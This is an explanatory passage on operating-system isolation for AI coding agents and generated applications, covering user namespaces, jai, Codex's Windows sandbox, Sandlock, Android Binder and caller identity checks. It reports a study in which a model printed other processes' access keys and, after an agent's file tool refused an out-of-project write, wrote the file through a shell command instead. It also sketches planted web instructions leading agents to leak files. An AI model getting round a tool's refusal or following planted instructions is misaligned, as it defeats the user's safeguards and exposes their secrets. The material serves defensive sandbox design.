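The first number is a UID inside the namespace, the second is the matching UID outside, and the third is how many consecutive UIDs the line covers. The program is now root inside its namespace and may call chroot there. When it tries to open a file that belongs to Bo's account, UID 1002, the kernel translates 0 back to 1001, compares it with 1002, and applies the file's permissions for other users because the two differ. The program cannot change the system clock, load a kernel module or create device files, because these actions affect the whole machine and require privilege in the original namespace.

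Setuid programs cause less trouble in a user namespace than in an ordinary user-built jail. The kernel ignores a program's setuid bit if the program's owner has no user ID inside the namespace. The real root has none in Ann's map, so root's setuid programs give her no extra privileges. UserFS achieved much the same result with its hierarchy of user IDs.

This map contains only one user, however, and an ordinary process may map only its own UID. An application that needs UIDs for Ann, Bo and Cy depends on the administrator. As shadow-utils' *SUBUID(5)* (2026) explains, the file `/etc/subuid` lists the extra UIDs that each account may use. A helper program, which shadow-utils' *NEWUIDMAP(1)* (2022) describes, checks that list before it sets the map. If the administrator grants UID 1100 the three UIDs from 100000 onwards, the application can have this map:

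```
0  1100    1
1  100000  3
```

Ann, Bo and Cy have user IDs 1, 2 and 3 inside the namespace, and 100000, 100001 and 100002 outside. The application's inner root can switch to any of them, but not to the real root or to another account on the machine. After a single grant from the administrator, the application has most of what UserFS offered. It still needs its own way to give a process just one user's identity, which a Ufile did directly.

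Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because a program with root privileges inside one can use parts of the kernel that only the administrator could once use. Ordinary programs can then exploit any flaw in those parts. By default, Ubuntu withholds these privileges from programs that lack a security profile allowing them.

The manual page records two security bugs of this general kind. One involved files that give a group fewer rights than everybody else. Leaving a group used to require privilege, but a process could now leave one inside its own namespace and gain access that its membership had denied it. Linux 3.19 fixed this bug, and Linux 5.12 fixed the other, which involved rights attached to program files. An operator who uses a namespace to separate Ann from Bo may therefore still want to stop the generated code from creating namespaces of its own.

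### Operating-system accounts for customers

A privileged program can give each customer an operating-system account without new kernel features. Web hosts offered such accounts before coding agents existed. Laravel's post *Forge* (2019) describes the company's server-management service, which let customers run the websites on one server under separate Linux users.

pactown's *User Isolation* describes a similar design in an open-source tool for deploying services. For a customer such as `user@example.com`, pactown creates a Linux account with a UID such as 60001 and a home directory with permissions 700. It then runs that customer's programs under the account.

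This works only if pactown runs as root. Without root, it still creates a directory for each customer, but all the files belong to pactown's own UID. Every customer's program also runs under that UID, so permissions of 700 don't keep one customer's program out of another's files. An operator who saw only the directories could easily miss this. Even with root, pactown separates only customers from each other. If the company is one customer, its whole expenses application runs under one UID, and Ann is no better protected from Bo than before.

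Open Terminal gives a language model a Linux system on which it can run commands and manage files. It is part of Open WebUI, a project that provides a web interface to language models. Open WebUI's *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.11.0* describes an optional multi-user mode, which began as a proposal and gives each person a separate account on the system. All the accounts share one *container*, a group of processes with its own view of the file system but the same kernel as the host.

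Open Terminal reads the user's identity from a field that Open WebUI adds to each request. It creates a Linux account on the person's first visit and uses sudo to run their commands under that account, so a script that an agent writes for Ann cannot open Bo's home directory. This multi-user mode is off by default and, according to Open WebUI's *Configuration Reference*, works only in the largest version of the software package, which includes sudo.

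Here too, UIDs were reused, so home directories left over from an earlier run could belong to the wrong UID. Open WebUI's notes for version 0.11.5 describe a fix that resets the directories' owner.

### The process that assigns the IDs

The kernel enforces whichever UID a process has, so users are separated only if the program that assigns the UID identifies them correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59224* (2026) records a failure of this kind in Open WebUI before version 0.10.0, with a severity of 8.0 out of 10. Open WebUI passed the user's identity to the terminal service without adequate protection against tampering, so the service could mistake one user for another, and the kernel would then have applied the wrong user's file permissions.

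The program that assigns user IDs can also act as any user it serves. In the DokuWiki experiment this program was `dokusu`, which could open every wiki user's Ufile. An error in its 160 lines could expose the whole wiki, but its privileges came from the wiki administrator's account, not from root. With user namespaces, root inside the namespace can act as any UID in the map. So can whoever holds the outside UID that created the namespace, because the kernel gives that UID full privileges over the namespace.

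Open Terminal's server keeps more privileges. At first it used sudo even to read a user's files. Open WebUI's notes for version 0.11.2 describe a change letting it read all home directories directly through group membership, although it still used sudo for writing. If the server now mixed up Ann's and Bo's requests while reading a file, the kernel would not block the read.

An operator can also connect the container to Docker, the program that manages containers on the host, so that agents can start their own containers. Open WebUI's notes for version 0.11.22 describe a fix that gives each new account access to that connection. Open WebUI's *Security Best Practices* warns that such access amounts to root on the host, so any user's agent could then read everyone's files.

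Even without Docker access, the project calls multi-user mode a "workspace split" and warns that any account can gain root inside the container. It recommends the mode only when the operator trusts all users equally, and recommends giving each person a separate container when users need protection from one another.

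## A separate account for a coding agent: jai

UserFS can give each user of an application a UID. A coding agent on a developer's computer poses a different problem because it normally runs under the developer's UID. jai, a free Linux tool from Stanford University, can start the agent under a separate account, but does not do so by default.

### What an agent can read with its user's UID

A new process receives the UID and groups of the process that started it. Suppose Cy maintains the expenses application on a Linux computer that also holds the receipts, with the same owners and permissions as in the OpenSSH example. He now has an ordinary login there, with UID 1003. When he starts a coding agent in his terminal, the agent and every command it runs have UID 1003 and belong to the group `approvers`.

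The agent can therefore read the private key that Cy uses to log in to other computers. Setting the file's permissions to 600 doesn't prevent this, because the agent has the owner's UID. The agent can also read Cy's browser data and both employees' receipts. If it reads a web page with a planted instruction, it might send any of these to a stranger.

Secrets held outside files are no safer, because Linux lets a process read the environment variables of other processes with the same UID, including any access keys. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ring-0 by Default* with the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). They ran each agent in a container without internet access and connected all three to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the agents stopped one process from reading another's keys.

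The researchers then asked the model to read such a key. It printed the key in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the key every time before printing, but nothing in Gemini CLI forced it to. With only five runs, a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The finding that no program blocked the access doesn't depend on these rates.

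The paper's title refers to the processor mode in which the kernel runs, but only as a comparison. An agent that Cy starts has all of Cy's rights but none of root's.

A check inside the agent program is a weak substitute for a separate UID, which applies to every command and helper process the agent starts. With approval prompts turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project directory, but the model wrote the file there with a shell command in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. Agents can also start helper agents, and in all 45 runs a helper could write outside the project directory exactly when its parent could.

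### Casual mode: the same UID and a protected home directory

To use jai, Cy types `jai` before the agent's usual command. According to Stanford's *FAQ*, a computer science professor wrote the tool by hand. He had earlier tried to have an AI write a container tool, which repeatedly left his computer needing a restart.

jai uses a *mount namespace*, a private arrangement of the file system for one group of processes. Unlike chroot, it can make some directories read-only and replace others. jai has three modes, which differ in the agent's UID and in what it finds in the home directory.

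The command `jai codex` starts Codex in casual mode, with Cy's own UID. The agent may change anything in the directory where Cy started it, here `/home/cy/expenses`. It has private temporary directories, and everything outside Cy's home directory is read-only. The rest of the home directory is an *overlay*, which combines two layers. The lower layer is Cy's real home directory, and the upper one is a directory for changes, `/home/cy/.jai/default.changes`. If the agent works on Cy's budget, the following happens:

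1. The agent opens `/home/cy/budget.ods` to read it. The upper layer has no file of that name, so the kernel supplies the original.
2. The agent changes the file. The kernel first copies it to the upper layer and then changes the copy.
3. The agent opens the file again and receives the changed copy. Outside the jail, Cy still sees the original.

This method is called *copy-on-write*. It prevents a mistaken command from deleting anything in Cy's home directory outside the project directory. It doesn't keep the budget secret, because the agent receives the original contents in step 1. File permissions don't keep it secret either, because the agent has the owner's UID.

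jai can hide individual files in casual mode, and by default it hides some common locations for keys, such as `.ssh`. It also removes environment variables whose names end in `_TOKEN`, `_KEY` or `_PASSWORD`. Both measures depend on someone predicting where the secrets are. Stanford's *Security Model* gives the example of a text editor that saves a backup of a hidden password file under a slightly different name, which leaves the backup visible.

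### Strict and bare mode

In strict mode the agent runs under a separate system account, also named `jai`, and starts with an empty home directory. Suppose this account has UID 990. The kernel refuses the agent's request for Bo's receipt because UID 990 neither owns the receipt nor belongs to `approvers`.

The agent still has to edit Cy's project, whose files belong to UID 1003. jai allows this with an *id-mapped mount*, which translates file owners in one directory, much as a user namespace translates the UIDs of processes. Inside the jail, Cy's project files appear to belong to UID 990. If the agent creates a file there, it belongs to UID 1003 on the disk, so Cy can use it normally.

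Bare mode also provides an empty home directory but keeps Cy's UID. It exists mainly for home directories on NFS, a system for storing files on another computer, because NFS doesn't support id-mapped mounts. An agent in bare mode cannot see Cy's budget, but it can still read the receipts, which are outside his home directory.

| The agent tries to | Without jai | Casual | Bare | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
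| run as UID | 1003 | 1003 | 1003 | 990 |
| change a project file | changes original | changes original | changes original | changes original |
| read `/home/cy/budget.ods` | reads | reads | not visible | not visible |
| change `/home/cy/budget.ods` | changes original | changes a copy | not visible | not visible |
| read Bo's receipt 417 | reads | reads | reads | refused |
| read a system file open to everyone | reads | reads | reads | reads |

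Cy gets strict mode if he asks for it or gives the jail a name. But according to Stanford's *Modes*, a named jail falls back to bare mode if the computer has no `jai` account, which would leave the agent with Cy's UID. The website warrants some caution because, according to its FAQ, a language model built it from the manual, and the website and manual give different options for naming a jail. Cy can check the mode by reading the variable `JAI_MODE` inside the jail.

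All strict jails on a computer use the same account. If Cy creates one jail for Claude Code and another for Codex, both agents have UID 990, but their separate home directories keep each from reading the other's access keys. Any agents Ann and Bo ran in strict mode on this computer would also have UID 990.

### The limits Stanford gives for jai

In every mode, each jail has its own *PID namespace*, a separate list of processes, so the agent cannot stop or inspect Cy's other programs. This should also prevent it from reading their environment variables as in the test by Li and colleagues, but programs inside the same jail remain exposed to each other.

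jai does not restrict the network, so an agent can send out whatever it can read. It can also destroy the whole project directory in every mode. As with chroot, files that were open before the jail started remain usable inside it. In casual mode, an agent with access to Cy's graphical session may be able to read his clipboard or send keystrokes to other windows.

Stanford calls jai a "casual sandbox" for tools that the user broadly trusts. It recommends a hardened container or a virtual machine for code from unknown sources, for separating several users, and for cases where an escape would have severe consequences, such as in financial systems. Based on that advice, Cy could use jai while an agent edits the expenses application, but the company shouldn't rely on jai to separate Ann from Bo once the application is running.

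### Codex on Windows: separate accounts for network control

OpenAI's Codex also uses dedicated accounts on Windows, for a different reason. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, explains why. By default, Codex may read almost any file, but it may write only in the project directory and needs the user's permission to use the internet. Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited these rules. AppContainer, its sandbox for apps, works for programs whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the user's real files and tools.

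The first version ran commands under the user's own account and limited writing with a *write-restricted token*. A token records the identity and privileges of a Windows process. A write-restricted token allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on an additional list have permission. Codex created an identity that belonged to no person, put it on the list, and gave it permission to write to the project directory. The agent could then read Cy's budget but not change it.

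Network access was harder to control. Windows Firewall can apply a rule to an account or a program, but not to an invented identity in a token. A rule for Cy's account would have blocked all his programs, and a rule for Python would have blocked his other Python programs. The first version instead set environment variables that directed network traffic to a dead address. Programs could ignore these settings, and even some harmless ones would have.

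OpenAI therefore had Codex create two local accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. Codex chooses the account for each command based on whether the command may use the network, and the write-restricted token still applies. An administrator has to approve the setup because ordinary users cannot create accounts or firewall rules.

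Vaughan (2026) notes in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* that these accounts can access only what someone has explicitly granted them. OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read the user's files, but Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile directory, so the setup program gives both accounts read access to the user's profile. Codex's offline account can therefore read Cy's private files, though it cannot send them out directly. In jai's strict mode, those files are hidden but the network stays open.

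If an administrator declines to set up the separate accounts, or company policy blocks the setup, Codex can fall back to the earlier design, which OpenAI's *Windows* documentation describes as weaker. The documentation also warns about folders that everyone can write to, which neither design can fully protect.

This design may not last. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduces an early preview of Execution Containers, which let developers set limits for an agent that Windows enforces. A third-party log of Codex's code changes on the website Navigara suggests that its developers added support for Execution Containers in September 2026 and began calling both existing sandboxes "legacy".

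### Sandlock: fewer rights under the same UID

A process can also lose access to private files without a change of UID. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux tool that does this without root. It relies mainly on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary process permanently give up access to files and network ports. Suppose Cy runs a generated script under Sandlock and allows it to read only the system's program directories and the project. If the script tries to open his private key, the file's permissions allow it because the UID is still 1003, but Landlock blocks it because the key isn't in a permitted directory.

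Sandlock also uses *seccomp*, a kernel filter for system calls, to block dangerous ones and to send some others to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing. For example, if a script may contact only one server, a connection request goes through these steps:

1. The script asks the kernel to open a connection, and the kernel pauses the request.
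2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the script's memory and checks the copy against Cy's list.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address and a duplicate of the script's socket. Otherwise it refuses.

Using a single copy matters because another part of the script could otherwise replace the address after the check.

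Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They compared it with Docker and used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, as an example of a busy server program.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's time |
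| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Median round trip for a 256-byte message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

In the Redis tests, the differences between Sandlock and no sandbox were within the normal variation between runs. Those tests used fixed rules that the kernel mostly enforces by itself. In the round-trip test, the supervisor handled every message, which added about 35 microseconds. This delay is negligible for an agent, since a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

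The developers also ran ten checks that the rules worked, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. None of the checks was an attempt to break out, and the developers describe their evaluation as preliminary.

Sandlock can give different rights to successive stages of a task. Cy could have one process read the receipts without network access and pass totals to a second process. The second process could contact a server but not open the receipts. If a planted instruction took over the first process, that process could not contact anyone directly. It could still put private details in the data it passes on, so Cy would have to control what the second process sends.

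Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't start if the kernel lacks the required features. This is safer than falling back to a weaker mode without the user noticing. But Wang and Zheng don't intend Sandlock to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they consider a microVM, which has its own kernel, the right choice when hostile users share a machine.

### How many people use a sandbox

These tools protect only the people who use them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal online survey of 80 respondents, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

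The 35 could give more than one reason for not using a sandbox. Twenty-one had never considered one, 11 knew of no good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only four had looked into one and found it too difficult. Among the 33 current and former users, eight reported having to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found sharing files difficult or slow.

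The sample is small and unrepresentative. Prasakis recruited people through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech, where he did the work as a course project. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects the true share using a sandbox to be much lower. The question was also ambiguous. Seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox considered their agent's built-in one sufficient, so some of them may have had protection that the survey did not count.

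Prasakis used the answers to design SideKernel, which runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. It makes the current directory available automatically and copies the user's agent settings, so there is less to set up. With a separate UID, hostile code running with the agent's rights can still read the access key that the agent needs for its model provider. SideKernel keeps this key on the host, where a small program adds it to the agent's requests. The key enters the virtual machine only if the user first logs in there, and SideKernel then removes it. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

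### Who can still cross

Root can read both Cy's home directory and the jail's, and can switch to either UID. jai needs root to set up the overlay and switch accounts. Stanford's *jai* manual says an administrator can install it as a setuid program owned by root or run it through sudo. A flaw in jai could therefore give an agent more power than it would have had without jai. jai requires Linux 6.13 partly because that version makes it easier to set up overlays without leaving a gap between a check and the action that follows.

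Sandlock's supervisor has only Cy's rights, so a flaw in it would not by itself give an attacker root, but it could still expose everything Cy can read. On Windows, the main Codex program runs as the real user and starts commands under the sandbox accounts, so it can also run a command without those accounts' limits. OpenAI offers this as full access mode.

As with chroot, anyone who can exploit a suitable kernel flaw can bypass jai or Sandlock. Of the two, jai leaves more of the kernel open to attack because it doesn't filter system calls.

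Cy can also give the agent too much access. By default, jai refuses to start in his home directory, because the agent would then have write access to everything there. Even a small grant can be too much if it lets the agent reach a program outside the jail. The manual warns that sharing the communication socket of the text editor Emacs lets a jailed program get the editor to run code with the user's full rights, which makes the editor a confused deputy.

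The project directory poses a similar risk, because Cy will probably run the code that the agent writes there. If he runs it outside the jail, it runs as UID 1003, even if the agent wrote it under UID 990. Some of it may run without his noticing, since the version-control program Git can execute scripts stored in a project's `.git` directory. Codex blocks its sandboxed commands from writing to that directory. With jai, Cy has to make it read-only himself, using a setting shown in the manual.

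## Communication in which the kernel names the caller: Android

jai's strict mode keeps an agent away from Bo's receipts by giving it another UID, but separated processes still have to exchange data. When Cy approves Bo's hotel bill, the expenses application has to ask the mail service to notify Bo, and the mail service needs to know who sent the request. A message that begins "from Cy" proves nothing, because Ann's process can write the same words.

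The kernel can reliably identify the sender because it carries the message and records each process's UID. Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets, relies on this throughout. It runs on the Linux kernel and gives each installed app its own UID, so the kernel separates two apps on a phone much as it separates two users on a shared computer. Apps communicate with each other and with the system's services through *Binder*, a message system whose driver is part of the kernel.

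### One Binder call, step by step

Suppose Ann's phone has the generated expenses app, with UID 10123, and a separate mail service that a person wrote, with UID 10150. The expenses app asks the service to send receipt 416. The Android Open Source Project's *Binder overview* describes how such a call travels. With a permission check added, it goes like this:

1. The app calls `sendReceipt(416)` on a *proxy*, an object in its own process that stands in for the mail service.
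2. The proxy packs a transaction. It contains an identifier for the service's object, an identifier for the method, and a copy of the number 416.
3. The proxy submits the transaction to the Binder driver, which works out which process hosts the object.
4. The kernel copies the transaction into the mail service's memory and attaches the sender's UID, 10123.
5. The kernel finds a free thread in the mail service to handle the transaction. The thread unpacks it and calls the service's own `sendReceipt` method.
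6. The method asks Binder for the caller's UID, receives 10123, and checks whether that UID may send receipts.
7. The result, or a refusal, goes back through the driver to the proxy, which returns it to the app as if the method had run locally.

aospbooks' *Binder IPC*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, explains that the driver supplies the sender's UID and process number in the transaction, and that the sender cannot forge them. If a game with UID 10131 sends the same request for receipt 416, the mail service receives 10131 in step 6 and can refuse the request.

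Somebody still has to write the check in that step. Android's own services contain many such checks. For example, when an app sends a request to open a screen, the main system process reads the app's UID and checks whether the app has the necessary permission.

An Android UID identifies an app, whereas the UIDs on the company's server identify people. If Ann and Bo share a tablet, each with a separate user profile, a service can also use Binder to find out which user the caller belongs to. A caller can attach a *work source*, the UID of whoever originally caused the work. Because the caller can set it to anything, Google's reference page for programmers, Android Developers' *Binder*, warns that a service should use it only if it trusts the calling UID.

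Android's overview does not include the time a Binder call takes. As a rough comparison, a short message's round trip without a sandbox took 20 microseconds on the workstation used in the Sandlock tests. That was not a Binder call, and the figure would be different on a phone.

### When a service acts under its own identity

The mail service may need to read its settings before it can send anything. Suppose another object in the same process holds them and allows only the mail service to read them. A call within one process doesn't go through the driver, so the thread's caller UID is still the expenses app's, and the settings object rejects the call.

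Binder lets the service set the caller's identity aside for a moment:

```java
checkMayMail(Binder.getCallingUid(), receiptId);
final long token = Binder.clearCallingIdentity();
try {
    settings.read();
} finally {
    Binder.restoreCallingIdentity(token);
}
```

The first line checks the expenses app. The second makes the mail service the caller for any later check on this thread, and returns a token that represents the previous identity. The settings object now gets 10150 as the caller's UID and allows the read. The last call uses the token to restore 10123.

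If the service cleared the identity before the check, `checkMayMail` would receive the service's own UID and would probably approve every request. The call that restores the identity belongs in a `finally` block, so that it runs even if reading the settings fails. Otherwise an error could leave the thread working under the service's identity instead of the app's.

Android's developers automated the search for such mistakes. *Introduce Android lint checks around Binder.clearCallingIdentity()*, as copied by OmniROM, a community version of Android, lists four checks. They find code that never uses the token, could overwrite it, clears the identity twice in a row, or restores the identity outside a `finally` block.

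### Peer credentials on ordinary Linux

The company's server runs ordinary Linux and doesn't need Binder. Processes on one machine can communicate through *Unix domain sockets*, which Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* describes. The mail service creates a socket and waits for connections. When a process connects, the kernel records its UID, group and process number, and the mail service can read this record, called the *peer credentials*. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, the manual page for a function that returns them, calls the mechanism reliable. A process can change the credentials the mail service receives only by connecting under a different UID.

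Binder supplies the caller's UID with every call, but peer credentials give the UID the process had when it connected. In the UserFS example, the web application's process starts under one UID and then switches to Ann's, 5001. If it connects to the mail service before the switch, the service still gets the old UID. A process can also pass an open connection to another process. If Cy's process passed its connection to Ann's, the service would treat Ann's requests as Cy's. The login program therefore has to switch to the user's UID before connecting to a service and leave no older connections open.

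The client can check the server in the same way. It sees the UID the server had when the server began to listen, as the Red Hat developer Tikhonov pointed out in a correction to the Linux manual. A server that starts as root, begins to listen and then switches to an ordinary UID still looks like root to its clients.

Linux can also attach credentials to individual messages. The sender supplies its process number, UID and group, and the kernel rejects values that don't belong to the sender. A process running as root can supply another process's values.

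### Why a process number is weaker

A service may want to know which program is calling, as well as for whom. It can look up the program's name from its *process number* (PID), but this is unreliable because the kernel reuses the number after a process ends. If the caller exits after sending its request, the service may look up the number and find an unrelated program. For this reason, the documentation for the Binder function *AIBinder_getCallingUid* in Fuchsia, another Google operating system, warns against using PIDs as security identifiers.

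According to Android Developers, a Binder service receives 0 instead of the caller's process ID (PID) if the caller has already died or has sent a one-way call, which gets no reply. A misbehaving app can send a one-way call even when the service expects to reply.

UIDs can be reused too, as UserFS showed, but usually only after someone deletes an account, whereas the kernel reuses PIDs during normal operation.

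Newer versions of Linux offer *process file descriptors*, or pidfds. Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)* defines a pidfd as a file descriptor that refers to a process. It still refers to that process after the process has ended, and never to a later one with the same process number. The article *what is a pidfd* lists a socket option that gives a service the pidfd of the process at the other end. The service can then check that the caller still exists before and after it looks up the program's details. A pidfd identifies a process, but the service still has to decide what that process may do.

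Some programs avoid identifying callers by running a separate copy of the service for each user. Open Sesame's *Multi-User* describes a password tool that does this. Each user has a socket in their own directory, under `/run/user/1000` or `/run/user/1001`. The company could run three mail services the same way, though each would still need rules about what it may send.

### The mail service's check

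Suppose the mail service has UID 1200 and may read every receipt so that it can attach the image to a message. Only Cy, UID 5003, may have it send an approval notice for receipt 417. The check needs only a few lines:

```
on a request for receipt n:
    caller = UID the kernel recorded for this connection
    if the kernel gave no UID: refuse
    receipt = record of receipt n
    if there is no such record: refuse
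    if caller is not receipt.approver: refuse
    if receipt has no approval on file: refuse
    send receipt.image to receipt.owner's address
```

The request contains only a receipt number. The service gets the caller from the kernel, and the approver and address from its own records. Two weaker versions would go wrong as follows:

| Request for receipt 417 | Service believes the name in the message | Service accepts any employee's UID | Check above |
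|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's process, UID 5001, claiming to be Cy | sends | sends | refuses |
| An unrelated program, UID 990, claiming to be Cy | sends | refuses | refuses |
| Cy's process, UID 5003, after approval | sends | sends | sends |

A person should write these lines, or at least review them carefully, rather than leave them to the agent that generated the rest of the application. They are short enough to read in a minute, and a mistake elsewhere in the application can't change the UID they receive.

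### When a failed lookup counts as root

A flaw in polkit, CVE-2021-3560, shows what can happen without the line that refuses a request with no UID. polkit is a Linux service that decides whether to allow an administrative task, such as creating an account, when an ordinary user's program requests it. Requests reach polkit through D-Bus, in which a broker process passes messages between programs, and polkit queries the broker for the sender's UID.

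In the affected versions, this lookup could fail while its function still returned success. The variable for the UID then kept its initial value of 0, which is root's UID, so polkit treated the unidentified caller as root and approved the request without a password. This let an ordinary user become administrator. Kevin Backhouse, a security researcher at GitHub, reported the flaw in 2021, when the faulty code was about seven years old.

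The error was to treat an unknown caller as a particular user. Programmers often choose 0 as a starting value, and 0 is also root's user ID. No caller had to forge an identity. The broker's answers were correct whenever it gave one, and so were polkit's rules for root.

Binder has a similar trap. If a service looks up the caller's UID on a thread that isn't handling a call, it gets its own UID. This might happen if the mail service passed Ann's request to a background thread and checked permission there. A newer function, `getCallingUidOrThrow`, throws an error instead, unless the service has deliberately cleared the identity.

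### Confused deputies

A service that knows its caller can still become a confused deputy. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using a case from a commercial time-sharing system. A compiler had permission to write to its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The customers' billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

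The operating system could identify the program making the request, and the compiler could identify its user. But nothing linked the file name to the person who had supplied it. The compiler had both its own permissions and its user's, and it had no way to specify which to use when it opened the file.

The same applies to the mail service. When it opens a receipt, the kernel checks the service's UID, 1200, even if Ann sent the request, so the service has to apply Ann's permissions itself for each operation and file. If a programmer later adds a function to resend old notices and forgets to check the approver, Ann can use it to get Bo's hotel bill.

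The last line of the pseudocode takes the recipient's address from the record instead of the request. If the request could name the recipient, generated code running as Cy could follow a planted instruction and ask the service to send receipt 417 to Ann. The service's checks would pass, because the caller really would be Cy, and Cy may read the receipt. The last line prevents this, but code with Cy's UID could still read the receipt and leak it in another way.

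When Ann calls a service, it could switch to her UID before it opens a file, so that the kernel applies her permissions instead of the service's. But a service that can switch to anyone's UID needs root privileges or something like UserFS's Ufiles, so a fault in it would do more damage.

### Holding a reference as permission

A *capability* is a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. A process can get one only from the system or from another process that already has it. Open file descriptors on Linux work this way, including the ones for terminals that OpenSSH's monitor passes to its child.

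With capabilities, the mail service wouldn't need access to the receipts. When Cy's process opened receipt 417, the kernel would check Cy's UID. The process would then send the open file to the mail service, which would attach whatever it received. Ann's process can't open the receipt, so it would have nothing to send. Hardy's compiler would also have been safe if users had supplied an open output file instead of a file name, because no user could have opened the billing file for writing.

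This removes the check that a programmer could forget, since the service has no excess authority to misuse. It has disadvantages of its own, however:

- Bo may also open receipt 417. Receiving the open file therefore doesn't show that Cy approved the claim, and the service still needs the caller's UID for that.
- A holder can pass the reference on. If hostile code running as Cy gave the open file to Ann's process, Ann could read it.
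- Withdrawing permission is harder. An administrator can change an identity rule in one place, but an open file remains usable until every process that has it closes it.
- A log of identities shows who asked for what. A reference alone doesn't record how its holder obtained it.

Identity checks suit decisions about people, such as who may approve a claim, and make those decisions easy to change later. Capabilities suit requests in which one program handles another's data. The mail service could reasonably use both, taking Cy's UID as evidence of the approval and reading the image from Cy's open file.

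Binder also combines object references with identity checks. Its driver counts references to objects, as Gargentas (2013) explained in conference slides, and a process can call an object only if it has received a reference to it. An app can create an object with no methods and share it as a token. But popular system services are available to almost every app, so having a reference to one does little to distinguish callers, and those services check UIDs.

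### Identity in calls between agents and tools

AI agents call tools and other agents, and the receiver often has weak evidence of who is calling. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, write that today's agents identify themselves with self-declared strings, much like a message that begins "from Cy". Their example is an agent that reviews code changes for another agent and cannot confirm who authorised the task. They propose that each agent enrol with a registry that issues cryptographic credentials, and that it pass on limited permissions in a chain the receiver can verify. They base their argument on security analysis and comparison with existing systems.

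In a system spread over several computers, no single kernel sees both ends of a call, so something else has to identify the caller. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that uses certificates. An *X.509 certificate* links an identity to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of the authority that issued it. Agyn starts a separate instance of an agent for each user and task and gives it a certificate. A call then works as follows:

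1. The instance connects to the platform's gateway. Each side proves that it has the key belonging to its certificate, before any application code runs.
2. The gateway reads the agent's identity from the certificate and passes it along with the request.
3. Each service further along receives that identity. Access rules limit the agent to the services it needs.

By default, the platform stops the instance after five minutes without activity and deletes its identity. Agyn also keeps access keys away from the process that runs the model and gives them only to the tool that needs them. If the expenses company used Agyn, Ann's agent and Bo's agent would have different certificates even if they came from the same definition. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that develops Agyn, compare its features with those of four other platforms but report no attacks or speed measurements.

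*Aegis OS* relies more on its own software to identify agents. The supervising program opens a separate network proxy for each sandbox and records which agent the proxy belongs to. The proxy ignores any name the agent puts in its request. On macOS, kernel rules let a sandboxed process reach only its own proxy. On Linux, sandboxes can see each other's sockets, so each connection must also present a random token that the supervisor gave to that sandbox. Peer credentials wouldn't distinguish the agents if they all ran under one person's UID. In its list of running agents, the supervisor records each process's start time with its PID, so a new process that reuses a PID can't take an old one's place.

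The proxy could be a confused deputy because it adds real access keys to the agents' requests. An agent might have a key for one project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and try to use it to publish that project's code elsewhere on the site. Each key therefore has rules limiting which addresses and kinds of request it can be used for. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a concept paper by Sharma and Shah (2026), proposes broader limits, including permitted ranges for a tool's parameters and an expiry time for each permission. It calls these permissions capabilities, and the system would refuse any request whose status is unclear.

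The developer of Aegis OS ran ten attacks on the separation of organisations and ten on the use of keys. All 20 failed on both macOS and Linux. With the rule that separates organisations switched off, all five messages to another organisation got through, but the store for shared files independently refused all five requests for its contents. The developer therefore added a second check to the message system. According to the paper, the attacks were written to test particular components, so the results show that each component works as intended but do not rule out other ways through.

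The same paper, dated October 2026, gives these average times on a computer with an Apple Silicon processor:

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a rule allows a request | 0.31 µs |
| Sending and receiving a message between agents | 1.06 µs |
| Reading a file through the supervisor's local web interface | 177 µs |

The supervisor evaluates the rule inside its own process, so the time for that step doesn't include a switch between processes. The message time is so short that it probably doesn't include one either. The time for the file request is closer to the delay a separate agent would have, but even that is short compared with the half a second or more that the paper assumes a language model takes to respond.

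### Root and relays

The kernel reports a process's UID correctly even when the wrong person controls the process. Root can start a program under Cy's UID, 5003, and the mail service will then receive that UID and send the notice. Root can also give a different UID when it attaches credentials to a message, replace the mail service, or change the kernel. On Android, the system process that starts apps also assigns their UIDs, so every Binder check depends on that process.

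Open Sesame claims that even root can't read the passwords it holds in memory, because a Linux feature removes the pages that store them from the kernel's normal view. That would block one way to get the passwords, but root could still replace the program that asks Ann for her master password.

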